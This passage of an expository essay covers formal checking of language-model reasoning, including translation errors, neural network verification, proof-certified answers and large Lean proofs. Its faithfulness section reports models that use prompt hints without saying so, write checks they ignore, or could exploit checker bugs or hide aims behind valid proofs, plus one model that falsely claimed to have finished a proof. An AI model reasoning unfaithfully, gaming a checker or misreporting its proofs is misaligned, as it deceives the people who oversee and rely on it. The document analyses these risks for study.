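Even a perfect translation carries any false premise into the proof. Nihill illustrates automated reasoning with the argument that sharks are fish and no fish live on land, so sharks do not live on land. The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but the second premise is false, since mudskippers are fish that spend much of their lives on land. The same premise would also yield a valid proof of the false conclusion that mudskippers do not live on land.

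A solver can detect premises that contradict each other, but a single false premise usually doesn't contradict the others. For example, no solver can detect that P1 is out of date, so somebody has to check it against the door system. Cook makes a similar point in the interview when he says that humans still decide "what should be true and not true".

Logic puzzles avoid this problem because their premises are true by stipulation. That makes them convenient for training, but rewarding a model for valid steps from given premises does not train it to question them. If the model can also supply its own premises, as in LogicReward, the reward can favour whichever premise completes the proof.

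### Adding up the errors

These errors determine how often a certified answer can be wrong. Suppose the checker is sound and uses the same convention for "false" as the question. If every translation is faithful and every premise is true, an accepted answer must be true. A wrong answer can pass only if at least one translation or premise is at fault, so

$$\Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}] \le \Pr[\text{mistranslation} \mid \text{accepted}] + \Pr[\text{false premise} \mid \text{accepted}].$$

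A bug in the checker would add a third term. The sum is an upper limit because some errors don't make the conclusion false, like the premise about fish in the proof about sharks. For a rough estimate, suppose a proof depends on six translated sentences, each with a 1% chance of error, and two premises, each with a 2% chance of being false. The limit is then 6 × 1% + 2 × 2% = 10%, however reliable the solver is.

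The probabilities must be calculated over accepted answers. If 5% of all questions are mistranslated, and the checker accepts answers to only 20% of questions, including all the mistranslated ones, then a quarter of the accepted answers rest on a mistranslation. Training against the checker can raise this share, as it can for any kind of error that the checker repeatedly accepts.

Both terms matter in VeriCoT's results. The last two columns show the share of final answers that were right, first among accepted chains and then among all chains.

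| Questions | Accepted chains | Right, if accepted | Right, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| Biomedicine | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |

In every accepted chain, Z3 confirmed that each step followed from the listed premises. About one in six accepted answers in biomedicine was still wrong, and acceptance raised the chance of a correct answer by only three percentage points. The check helped most on the puzzles, where the text supplies nearly all the premises.

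*Position* (2026), a paper on constraint problems such as Sudoku, argues that a system with a sound checker keeps its guarantee even when a language model does the translating, because the checker still certifies every accepted step. It adds that a language model acting as the judge would make soundness a matter of probability. The argument is right about the formulas, but the paper's main example, a 95.08% success rate on miniF2F, doesn't test translation because miniF2F is a set of mathematics problems already stated in formal language.

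The workflow in *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) translates both an ordinary program and its documentation into the language of a verifier. The paper does not claim end-to-end verification of the original program, because nobody has formally established that all the translations are right.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it describes what actually led the model to its answer. Xu and colleagues instead use "faithful" to mean a right answer without flawed reasoning. The two properties are independent. Suppose the prompt about Alex includes the remark "I think the answer is yes", and the model adopts this opinion and then writes the two-step derivation. The derivation is valid but unfaithful in the first sense, because it omits the remark that led to the answer. If the remark had been "I think the answer is no", the model would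 have argued for "no".

Xu and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that tested for this. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to their prompts and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked paired questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time.

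Models can also write down a check and ignore its result. Bao and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, contradictory premises: A implies B, A is true, and B is false. It often noted the inconsistency while reviewing the premises and then concluded B anyway. It gave the answer the benchmark required, "false", on only 56% of 800 such questions.

They also trained models to begin every response by verifying the facts. After only the first two of the four training stages, a model could score 100% on the original rules but 32.7% on logically equivalent rules worded differently. A model that derived its answers through the steps it wrote should not depend so heavily on wording. It had more likely learned to recognize familiar patterns and to write the verification step without using it to reach its answers.

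PROOF-R1 gives a weaker hint of the same kind. Without the verifier's credit in training, far fewer of Qwen3-8B's steps on hard problems passed the rule check, but its answer accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 90.3%. This suggests that the model reached many of its answers without relying on the listed proof. The evidence is indirect, because the rule check also rejects some valid steps.

That other route may be the free-form analysis that the model writes before its list of steps. The reward does not require the two to agree, so a model can settle on an answer in the analysis and then write steps that will pass the proof checker.

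### When a valid certificate is enough

One reply is that how the model reached its answer does not matter if the proof is valid. A proof that Alex has access is equally good whether the model found it by careful deduction, guessed the answer first or copied it from the prompt. People already judge mathematics this way, accepting a theorem once someone has proved it, even if the idea came from a dream.

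The reply is correct when the only question is whether a particular conclusion follows from particular premises, as with a mathematical theorem, a program that must meet a specification, or an access decision under fixed rules. In these cases, faithfulness does not affect whether the answer is right, and a user who has run the checker gains nothing by knowing how the model reached the answer.

The reply fails when somebody uses the certificate as evidence about the model. Suppose a developer reads 1,000 valid derivations and concludes that the model can answer access questions without a checker. If the model took its answers from hints in the prompts and worked backwards, its accuracy will drop without them. The same problem affects anyone who reads the reasoning to find out whether a model is relying on forbidden information or pursuing an aim of its own, because a proof checker would accept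 a valid argument written to conceal either.

Proof checking also fails when several answers are correct and the choice among them matters. Suppose company rules allow a review of any employee who hasn't renewed their badge within a year. Fifty employees qualify, and the manager asks a model to name five. The model picks the five with foreign-sounding names and gives a valid proof that each one qualifies. The proofs are all sound, but they don't show why the model chose these five over the other 45.

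## Proving a property of the network itself

A valid certificate for one answer is weak evidence that the model's other answers are correct. Relying on the model without a checker requires a model guarantee, a theorem about the trained weights that covers every input in a stated set. Researchers have proved such theorems mostly for networks much smaller than language models and for properties much simpler than correct reasoning.

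### Bounds on a network with two neurons

Suppose a small network replaces the program that controls the door to Alex's office. It reads two numbers, $e$ for engineer and $m$ for manager, and computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ e+m), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ e+m-1), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2.$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. The door opens if the score is above 0.5. If each field is 0 or 1, the score is 1 for anyone who is an engineer or a manager and 0 for everyone else, as the specification requires.

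Now suppose a scanner reads the fields and can return any value between 0 and 1. A developer wants to prove that the door opens whenever $e$ is at least 0.9, whatever the value of $m$. There are infinitely many such inputs, so the developer cannot run the network on each one.

Interval bound propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single values. With $e$ in [0.9, 1] and $m$ in [0, 1], the sum $e+m$ lies in [0.9, 2]. So $h_1$ lies in [0.9, 2], $h_2$ lies in [0, 1], and the score lies between 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range includes values below 0.5, so the proof fails.

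The door does open for all these inputs, because the true range of the score is [0.9, 1]. The bound of −0.1 combines the smallest $h_1$, which requires $e+m=0.9$, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $e+m=2$, and no input satisfies both. Interval bounds are sound because the true range always lies inside them, but a failed proof doesn't show that some input violates the property.

A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the inputs. If it cuts the range of $m$ into quarters, the lower bound on the score is 0.65 in each quarter, which completes the proof. It can also keep each bound as a formula in the inputs. On this range, $h_2$ is never above the straight line $(e+m-0.9)/1.1$, so the score is at least

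$$(e+m) - \frac{e+m-0.9}{1.1}.$$

This expression is smallest at $e+m=0.9$, where it equals 0.9, and a single pass proves the property. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents zonotopes as the next step beyond intervals. They also track how different quantities depend on the same inputs.

Interval bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Suppose every layer replaces two numbers $a$ and $b$ with $a+b$ and $a-b$. Two layers turn them into $2a$ and $2b$, so the true ranges double, but the interval bounds quadruple. After 20 layers, the bounds are 1,024 times too wide.

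Splitting also takes a lot of computation. In the example, $h_2$ is hard to bound because its input can be positive or negative. A verifier can treat the two cases separately, but 100 such neurons can produce $2^{100}$ combinations, about $10^{30}$.

### What verifiers can handle

The annual neural network verification competition shows what current tools can do. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Solving one means proving that a network has some property on a set of inputs, or finding a counterexample. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like the one above with splitting. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Teams that build verifiers proposed many of the problems, so we shouldn't expect the same success rate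 on an arbitrary network.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but size is only part of the difficulty. A network with 67 million parameters appears in a set of problems with two inputs. The two image classifiers that use the transformer architecture, as language models do, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. They classify about 60% of small images correctly, and the property to prove is that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range doesn't change the label.

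Transformers are hard to verify because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains. For example, if $x$ lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts $x \cdot x$ in [−1, 1], although a square is never negative. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that researchers have addressed transformers "only sparingly so far".

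One set of competition problems involves language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons then sorts these lists into two classes, for example by whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. Researchers paraphrase a sentence in many ways and draw a box around the resulting lists, treated as points. The verifier proves that the small network gives every point in the box the same class. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase can land outside the box.

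Verifiers can also be wrong, so they belong to the trusted base. Eight of the 13 tools at least once gave an incorrect result or reported a counterexample without supplying it. α,β-CROWN had one such case, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and the runner-up, which Claude Code wrote over two months, had none. Tools must supply counterexamples that the organizers can check, but they don't yet have to supply proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers.

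Several groups have used logical rewards to train models with seven billion parameters, about 90,000 times as many as the biggest of those transformer classifiers. Such a model also runs once per token and samples each token at random, which tools for image classifiers don't model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify properties of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, one layer at a time because the tools do not yet scale to the full model.

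### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network computes its answers can help researchers shorten a proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each model has one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models answer 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs correctly.

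An attention layer gives each number in the input a weight and adds up the weighted contributions. The researchers calculated from the trained parameters that each model gives a number about 3.4 times the attention weight of the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore dominates the output.

They turned this explanation into proofs of a lower limit on accuracy over all inputs. The simplest proof runs the model on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them, which leaves far fewer cases to check. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

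| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use approximations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but bound the parts of each sum separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, so the lower figures come from weaker proofs. The last row repeats the mistake in the door example, where the interval bound gave $e+m$ two values at once. Gross and colleagues found that the bound was tighter when their explanation matched the weights more closely, even among proofs of the same length.

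The main obstacle was noise, the small errors with no visible pattern that the approximations leave. These errors mostly cancel in the real network. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof must assume the worst case, in which they add up. This made one error bound orders of magnitude too large. The researchers suspect that often no short explanation exists. If so, the problem will get worse with longer chains of layers. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, but the result would no longer be a proof.

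Later work uses the method mainly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a general test, in which a better explanation gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof. Other researchers prove narrower statements about larger networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies claims about attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, for small neighbourhoods around five text samples. Ladner and Althoff study the simplified networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model to interpret it. They prove limits on how far such a network can differ from the GPT-2 layer it represents when words are replaced with synonyms. In later layers the difference was arguably too large for the interpretation to be meaningful.

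### Sound bounds for one prompt

A different approach treats the network as a black box that returns probabilities for the next token. For a fixed prompt, the possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of a correct response is the sum of the probabilities of all the correct ones. There are far too many to list, but a partial list gives sound bounds on this sum.

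Suppose a model answering the question about Alex writes "Yes." with probability 0.70 and "No." with probability 0.10, and nobody has examined the other responses, which have a total probability of 0.20. The probability of a right answer is at least 0.70 and at most 0.90. If the next response examined is "He does.", which has probability 0.12, the lower limit rises to 0.82. These limits are certain, unlike limits estimated from samples.

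Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) built BEAVER, a method that always extends the most probable unfinished response. They prove that no method of this kind can resolve every response above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the network. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts designed to elicit toxic text, insecure code or private email addresses. They call a prompt risky if the model produces such output more than 10% of the time. Of 300 toxicity prompts for Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER proved 279 risky and one safe, and left 20 undecided. A method that sampled responses and added up their probabilities proved only 34 risky with the same computing budget. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

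Undecided cases were more common for code, at 120 to 161 of 300 prompts depending on the model. The rules came from existing checkers, such as a toxicity classifier, so a false acceptance by a checker carries over into the bound. Responses were at most 16 or 32 tokens long.

Length is a serious problem for reasoning because any single long response is very improbable. If the tokens of a model's most probable response have a geometric mean probability of 0.95, the response has a probability of about 19% at 32 tokens and about 2 in 10 million at 300 tokens. At 300 tokens, accounting for even half of the total probability would take more than two million responses. For models that reason at length, Wadhwa and colleagues sample a reasoning chain and bound only the short answer that follows it. On the code task, they sampled chains that drafted code the checker accepted, but the final answer still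 had more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule for 22% of these chains in one model and 49% in another.

Two other papers build similar trees. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) steers the search towards harmful responses and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm, so the method can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) keeps only the most probable branches and counts everything it discards as unknown.

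A bound proved for one prompt does not apply to others. If the name in the question changes from Alex to Bartholomew, the network computes new probabilities at every step, and the proof for Alex does not limit how much they change. Sampling many prompts and proving a bound for each gives a statistical guarantee about the distribution they were sampled from.

For a small, finite set of questions, however, one could bound every prompt. Suppose a template says that a named employee is an engineer, says that they are not, or doesn't mention it, and does the same for whether they are a manager. With 1,000 names, this makes 9,000 questions. Wadhwa and colleagues processed 300 prompts in under 25 minutes by running 32 at a time, so 9,000 would take about half a day at that rate. If the bounds were tight enough, they would give a probabilistic model guarantee for a large language model, though only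 for short answers to these exact questions.

### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers argue that proofs about advanced AI are impossible in principle. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) rely on classic results about computation. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no method can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

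For any program $P$, we can build a system that answers access questions. Given a question of $n$ words, the system first runs $P$ for $n$ steps. If $P$ has stopped by then, the system answers with a fallacy, and otherwise it answers correctly. The system is right on every question exactly when $P$ never stops. A method that could decide correctness for every system could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

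The theorem rules out a method that works for every system, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular one. For example, a program that answers "uncertain" to everything can be proved never to claim that Alex lacks access. seL4 has a proof even though no method could verify every operating system. Developers can also build systems that are easier to prove things about.

The construction also requires questions of unlimited length. A language model with a maximum input and output length has finitely many possible inputs and responses, so a program could in principle check any decidable property of its responses by trying them all. An agent with external memory and no time limit is closer to the theorem's assumptions, but the theorem still doesn't rule out a proof about that particular agent.

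For bounded systems, the obstacle is computation time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 result that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The paper adds that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The competition results support this, since the winning tool solved 94% of its problems within their time limits.

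### The missing specification

More computing power would not solve the harder problem, which is that nobody has agreed on a formal specification of "reasons correctly" for free text. For an image classifier, the property is that one output number stays larger than the others. For a written argument, the specification would have to identify every string of English that expresses a valid derivation, including "He's an engineer, so he's in".

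The translation problem is harder here. When a system checks a single answer, someone can read the formulas and compare them with the sentences. A theorem about the weights needs a rule that translates every possible response correctly, including those that nobody has read. It also needs a formally defined set of questions, such as the 9,000 from the template. "All access questions in English" doesn't define such a set.

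Researchers can replace the missing specification with a program that gives a verdict on any text. Wadhwa and colleagues do this and state that their guarantees are relative to the checker. Researchers can also restrict the output. If the model may write only "yes", "no" or "uncertain", the specification for the template questions is exact, but it covers only the answers, not the reasoning. PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 require a list of formulas, so "every listed step is valid" is a precise property, but it doesn't cover the prose before the list.

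### Could logical rewards make a network easier to verify?

Training can make verification easier. Ladner and Althoff retrained a stand-in for one GPT-2 layer with a loss that included the verifier's bounds, and the proved limit on its error fell by about 90%. Several image classifiers in the competition were trained similarly, which reduced their accuracy. One labels 57% of images correctly, and verification confirms that the labels of 35% of images are correct and robust to pixel changes of up to 8/255.

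The loss in these methods depends on how tight the bounds on the network are, while a solver's reward depends only on the text the network writes. Two networks can behave identically and differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. One set of competition problems uses Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network into an equivalent one on which the same property is harder to prove. A reward computed from responses would score both versions the same, so training on it would not favor the one that is easier to verify.

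Logical rewards could still help with bounds on a single prompt. The amount of computation BEAVER needs depends on how many partial responses have a probability above the tolerance, and a model that has learned a fixed proof format may spread its probability over fewer of them. The LogicReward, PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 papers report accuracy and step quality but no such bounds, so this benefit is a conjecture. One could test it by running BEAVER on the same prompts before and after training. Narrower bounds alone would not show better reasoning, since a model that almost always writes the same fallacy also takes little computation to verify.

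## Checking every answer before it is released

Nobody can yet prove from a large language model's weights that all its answers are right. But a developer can place a checker between the model and the user and release only answers whose proofs the checker accepts. Omohundro proposes this kind of gatekeeper, which guarantees the released answers even if the model is unreliable.

### A guarantee that holds for any model

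Proof assistants have long separated finding a proof from checking it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes Lean's kernel as a small trusted component that must check every proof, whatever program or person wrote it. Proof-carrying code, on which Tegmark and Omohundro build, does the same for software from untrusted sources. Some ordinary algorithms also certify their results. A program asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 can return 6 together with the equation

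$$84 \times (-1) + 30 \times 3 = 6.$$

The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A faulty program that returned 3 could not supply such an equation, because $84u + 30v$ is a multiple of 6 for all integers $u$ and $v$.

The guarantee has a short proof. Suppose the system releases an answer $y$ to a question $x$ only after the checker accepts it with some certificate $c$.

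1. If the system released $y$, the checker accepted $(x, y, c)$ for some $c$, because the system releases nothing else.
2. If the checker accepted $(x, y, c)$, then $y$ is a correct answer to $x$, because the checker is sound.
3. So every released answer is correct.

The argument holds for a model before and after training with logical rewards. It even holds for a model trained to fool the checker, because soundness covers every possible certificate.

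An accepted proof is therefore only as reliable as the checker. According to Breitner, people found very few bugs that affected the soundness of Lean's checkers for many years. Then AI models became good at finding such bugs, and in 2026 there was a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless told to. But there is more reason to worry when a model is trained against a checker, because a reward for accepted proofs also rewards exploits.

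One defence is to require several checkers to accept each certificate. The combination is sound if at least one checker is, because that checker rejects every certificate for a wrong answer. Even if none is sound, the same false proof would have to pass all of them. Lean's developers encourage people to write alternative checkers, and Breitner counts 36. He also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. Some program had to check that proof too, so this reduces the trusted base but does not eliminate it.

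### What training changes

Training cannot strengthen a guarantee that already holds for any model. It can raise coverage, the share of questions for which the system has a certified answer to release. If the model finds an accepted proof with probability $p$ per try, and the system allows $n$ independent tries, it answers the question with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Suppose a logical reward lifts $p$ from 30% to 60%. Coverage in five tries rises from $1 - 0.7^5$, about 83%, to $1 - 0.4^5$, about 99%, so the system leaves about 1 question in 100 unanswered instead of 17. The error rate among released answers stays at zero.

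This calculation assumes that every question is equally hard for the model. The last row of the table shows a model that has the same average success rate after training but always succeeds on some questions and never on others.

| Model | Success per try, on average | Coverage in five tries | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 30% on every question | 30% | 83% | 0 |
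| After training, 60% on every question | 60% | 99% | 0 |
| After training, 100% on 60% of questions and 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% | 0 |

In the last case, training doubled the success rate per try and lowered coverage in five tries by 23 points. The case is extreme, but reinforcement learning does make a model's responses to a prompt more alike, which makes extra tries less useful. A developer who cares about coverage should measure it with the number of tries the finished system will allow, because accuracy on a single try can rise while coverage falls.

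Extra tries are harmless only if the checker is sound. If it has a bug, each extra try at a question the model can't prove is another chance for a false proof to pass. If one try in 1,000 produces such a proof, the chance that the system releases a false answer within 1,000 tries is about 63%. The same risk arises if the model occasionally mistranslates the question into a formula that is easier to prove.

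### Self-proving models

In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum defined self-proving models, which answer a question and then convince a verifier that the answer is correct. The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which the verifier may send the prover a series of challenges. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) gives the two requirements for a useful system. Completeness means that the prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and soundness means that the prover cannot convince the verifier of a false one.

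A standard example is checking a claimed product $C$ of two large matrices $A$ and $B$. The verifier draws a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least one half. If the verifier repeats the check with 20 independently drawn lists, a wrong product passes every check with probability at most about one in a million.

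In self-proving models the two requirements have different scopes, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains. Soundness must hold against every prover, but the model only has to convince the verifier on average over some distribution $D$ of questions. In symbols, for a verifier $V$ and a small number $s$,

$$\forall x,\ \forall \text{ provers}:\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts a wrong answer to } x] \le s, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}[V \text{ accepts the model's answer}] \ge \alpha.$$

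The first condition is a property of the verifier, and one can prove it before any model exists. The second describes the trained model, and $\alpha$ is its coverage in one try. Together they limit the model's error rate on $D$. The verifier accepts with probability at least $\alpha$ and accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$, so the model is right with probability at least $\alpha - s$.

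One of the two training methods for self-proving models learns from the verifier's feedback, much like training against the imperfect checker in the earlier example, where false acceptances grew from 0.9% to 8.3% of responses. Here such growth is limited, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$, however long the model trains. This limit requires a new random list $r$ for each check. If the training software reused the same list, a model could learn to write wrong products whose errors cancel for that list, and the verifier would accept them all.

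Amit and co-authors also prove a convergence theorem for training, which concerns how often the model convinces the verifier. If a real network does not meet the theorem's assumptions, the system may answer fewer questions, but a wrong answer is no more likely to pass.

Their experiment was on greatest common divisors, a very favourable task because the question is already formal and a few lines of arithmetic can check the answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models and similar work rely on handwritten verifiers. For most questions in ordinary language, nobody knows how to write one. A learned verifier could cover more questions, but somebody would have to show that the network is sound for all inputs.

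### Forbidding invalid steps during generation

The systems described so far let the model finish and then accept or reject the result. A system can also block invalid steps while the model is writing. LogicGuide (2024) does this for logical deductions, and *Logically Constrained Decoding* (Ma and Hu, 2025) does it for chess moves and proofs in propositional logic. Before the model writes each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a legal move or proof step and sets the probability of all others to zero. The software then samples from the rest, keeping their relative probabilities the same. The model's weights don't change.

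Ma and Hu tested nine openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters in games against the chess program Stockfish. Each model played 100 games with the constraint and 100 without.

| How the game ended | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The model attempted an illegal move | 897 | 0 |
| The model lost | 3 | 898 |
| Draw | 0 | 2 |

Without the constraint, the models made about five moves on average before an illegal one. With it, they made only legal moves but won no games. They had to choose each move without writing out their reasoning first, which may have weakened their play. Even so, the constraint guarantees only that the moves are legal. Similarly, a derivation can be full of valid steps and never answer the question.

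The proof experiment used resolution, a single rule that combines "A or x" with "B or not x" to give "A or B". For example, "Alex is an engineer or a manager" and "Alex is not a manager" give "Alex is an engineer". To prove that a set of assumptions is contradictory, one applies the rule until nothing is left on either side of the "or". The models had to prove that three pigeons cannot occupy two holes without sharing. None of the nine models produced a correct proof in 50 attempts without the constraint, but every model succeeded every time with it.

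The models' choices explain only part of this score. A proof about three pigeons and two holes needs six variables, one for each pairing. Each variable can appear plainly, appear negated or be absent from a statement, so there are $3^6 = 729$ possible statements. Ma and Hu point out that their program can also rule out repeated and trivial statements. If it does, a legal step always remains until the contradiction appears, because resolution is a complete method. A program that chose legal steps at random would also reach the contradiction within 729 steps, though perhaps not within the experiment's limit of 1,000 tokens.

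With four pigeons and three holes there are $3^{12}$ possible statements, about 530,000, so the choice of steps matters. The list of legal steps was too long for Ma and Hu to finish the experiment until they also forbade needlessly long statements. Qwen2.5-7B then completed the proof. ChatGPT-5, working without constraints, took 74 valid steps on the same problem and then falsely claimed to have reached a contradiction.

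Listing every legal step slows generation more as the proof grows. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 24.7 tokens per second during a proof of 126 statements and 5.5 during one of 627. Richer tasks, such as writing programs, are harder to constrain. The software must decide at every token whether the unfinished text can still become a correct program, which can be as hard as writing the program. Ma and Hu leave Lean proofs and code generation to future work.

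Blocking tokens one at a time also gives different results from rejecting finished responses. Suppose a model starts its derivation about Alex with "Managers" 90% of the time and "Engineers" 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after "Managers" are valid, while all of its continuations after "Engineers" are. If a system discards invalid responses and tries again, 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.009), or 92%, of the derivations it releases will start with "Engineers". A token-by-token constraint allows both opening words, since each has some valid continuation, so 90% of responses still start with "Managers". The constraint then forces the model to write valid continuations that it would otherwise have written only 1% of the time, and these are unlikely to be useful.

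The constraint covers only the part of the output that the program can interpret. In the resolution experiments, the models could write unchecked free-form comments between the steps.

### How a system loses the guarantee

In practice, a system that declines to answer is unpopular, so developers are tempted to make it answer anyway. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on logic questions whose answers are "true", "false" or "unknown", rewarding right answers and proofs that Lean accepts. For each question, the model writes a case for each of the three answers, attaching a Lean proof to the "true" or "false" case if it claims to have one. If Lean rejects a proof, the model sees the error messages and can try to repair it up to three times.

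The repairs raised the share of accepted proofs from 42.3% to 76.4%. Four independent tries, each with a 42.3% chance of success, would have reached 89% even without the Lean error messages available to a repair. The shortfall suggests that the remaining failures are concentrated in questions the model cannot prove, as in the last row of the coverage table.

If the model still has no valid proof, VeriLogic releases the model's own prediction, so the system answers every question. The first line of the soundness proof then no longer holds, because the checker has not accepted every released answer. The reported accuracy, 96.53% on average for Qwen3-8B, includes both proved and unproved answers.

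An average accuracy hides the difference between proved and unproved answers. Suppose a system proves 76% of its answers and gets 85% of the others right, for an overall accuracy of 96.4%. If the developer labels each answer as proved or unproved, users can rely on the proved ones, provided the translation and premises are correct, and be careful with the rest. Without labels, they have to treat every answer as 96.4% reliable.

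VeriLogic's "unknown" answers never come with a proof. Chen and colleagues state that two failed proof attempts do not show that the premises leave the question open. A different certificate could show that they do. For the question about Alex without P3, this certificate would be two possible offices that both satisfy the premises, one where Alex has access and one where Alex does not. A checker would only need to test each premise in each office. When Z3 returns "sat" for both answers, it has found two such situations.

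This works for puzzles with a few named people, but not for every question in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". Some sets of statements are true only in infinite situations, and Church and Turing's results from the 1930s imply that no sound checker can have a certificate for every correct "unknown". A system that requires certificates must therefore sometimes give no answer when "unknown" is correct.

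The test questions probably inflate coverage as well. Chen and colleagues kept a "true" or "false" question only if they already had a proof that Lean accepted. The fallback would have to handle more answers on questions that nobody had proved beforehand.

### Machine-checked proofs by late 2026

When the question is formal from the start, the design has been used at very large scale. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He worked on it with the language model Claude, and the proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

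A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. Their checks went through the trusted base item by item:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
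- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers accepted the proof, including Lean's kernel and con-leche.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not rest on assumptions that the model added. One independent checker verified the entire proof in under 28 minutes. People had to read the short statement of the theorem, but machines could check the 17 million lines of proof.

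A certificate of this kind establishes that the theorem is true but may not help anyone understand why. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that he did not understand the proof yet (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). He still thought there was a very good chance it would satisfy him, because the computer is "way pickier than I am".

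Models have also translated existing proofs into Lean. Anthropic reports that a team of agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks, following Andrew Wiles's original argument and writing about six billion tokens. The version that Lean checked in August has about 13 million lines and is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, writes that OpenAI needed 17 hours to verify its 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations in Lean. He estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, or 800 hours a page, which is a rough guess. The first figure is elapsed time on machines and the second is human labour, but even a tenth of his estimate is far more than 17 hours.

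Specifications for software take more care to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem that produced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on many generated inputs to make them crash. Claude turned existing tests into formal specifications and wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026).

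The work also exposed bugs that testing had missed for years. The news site RBC-Ukraine reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* that one bug, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

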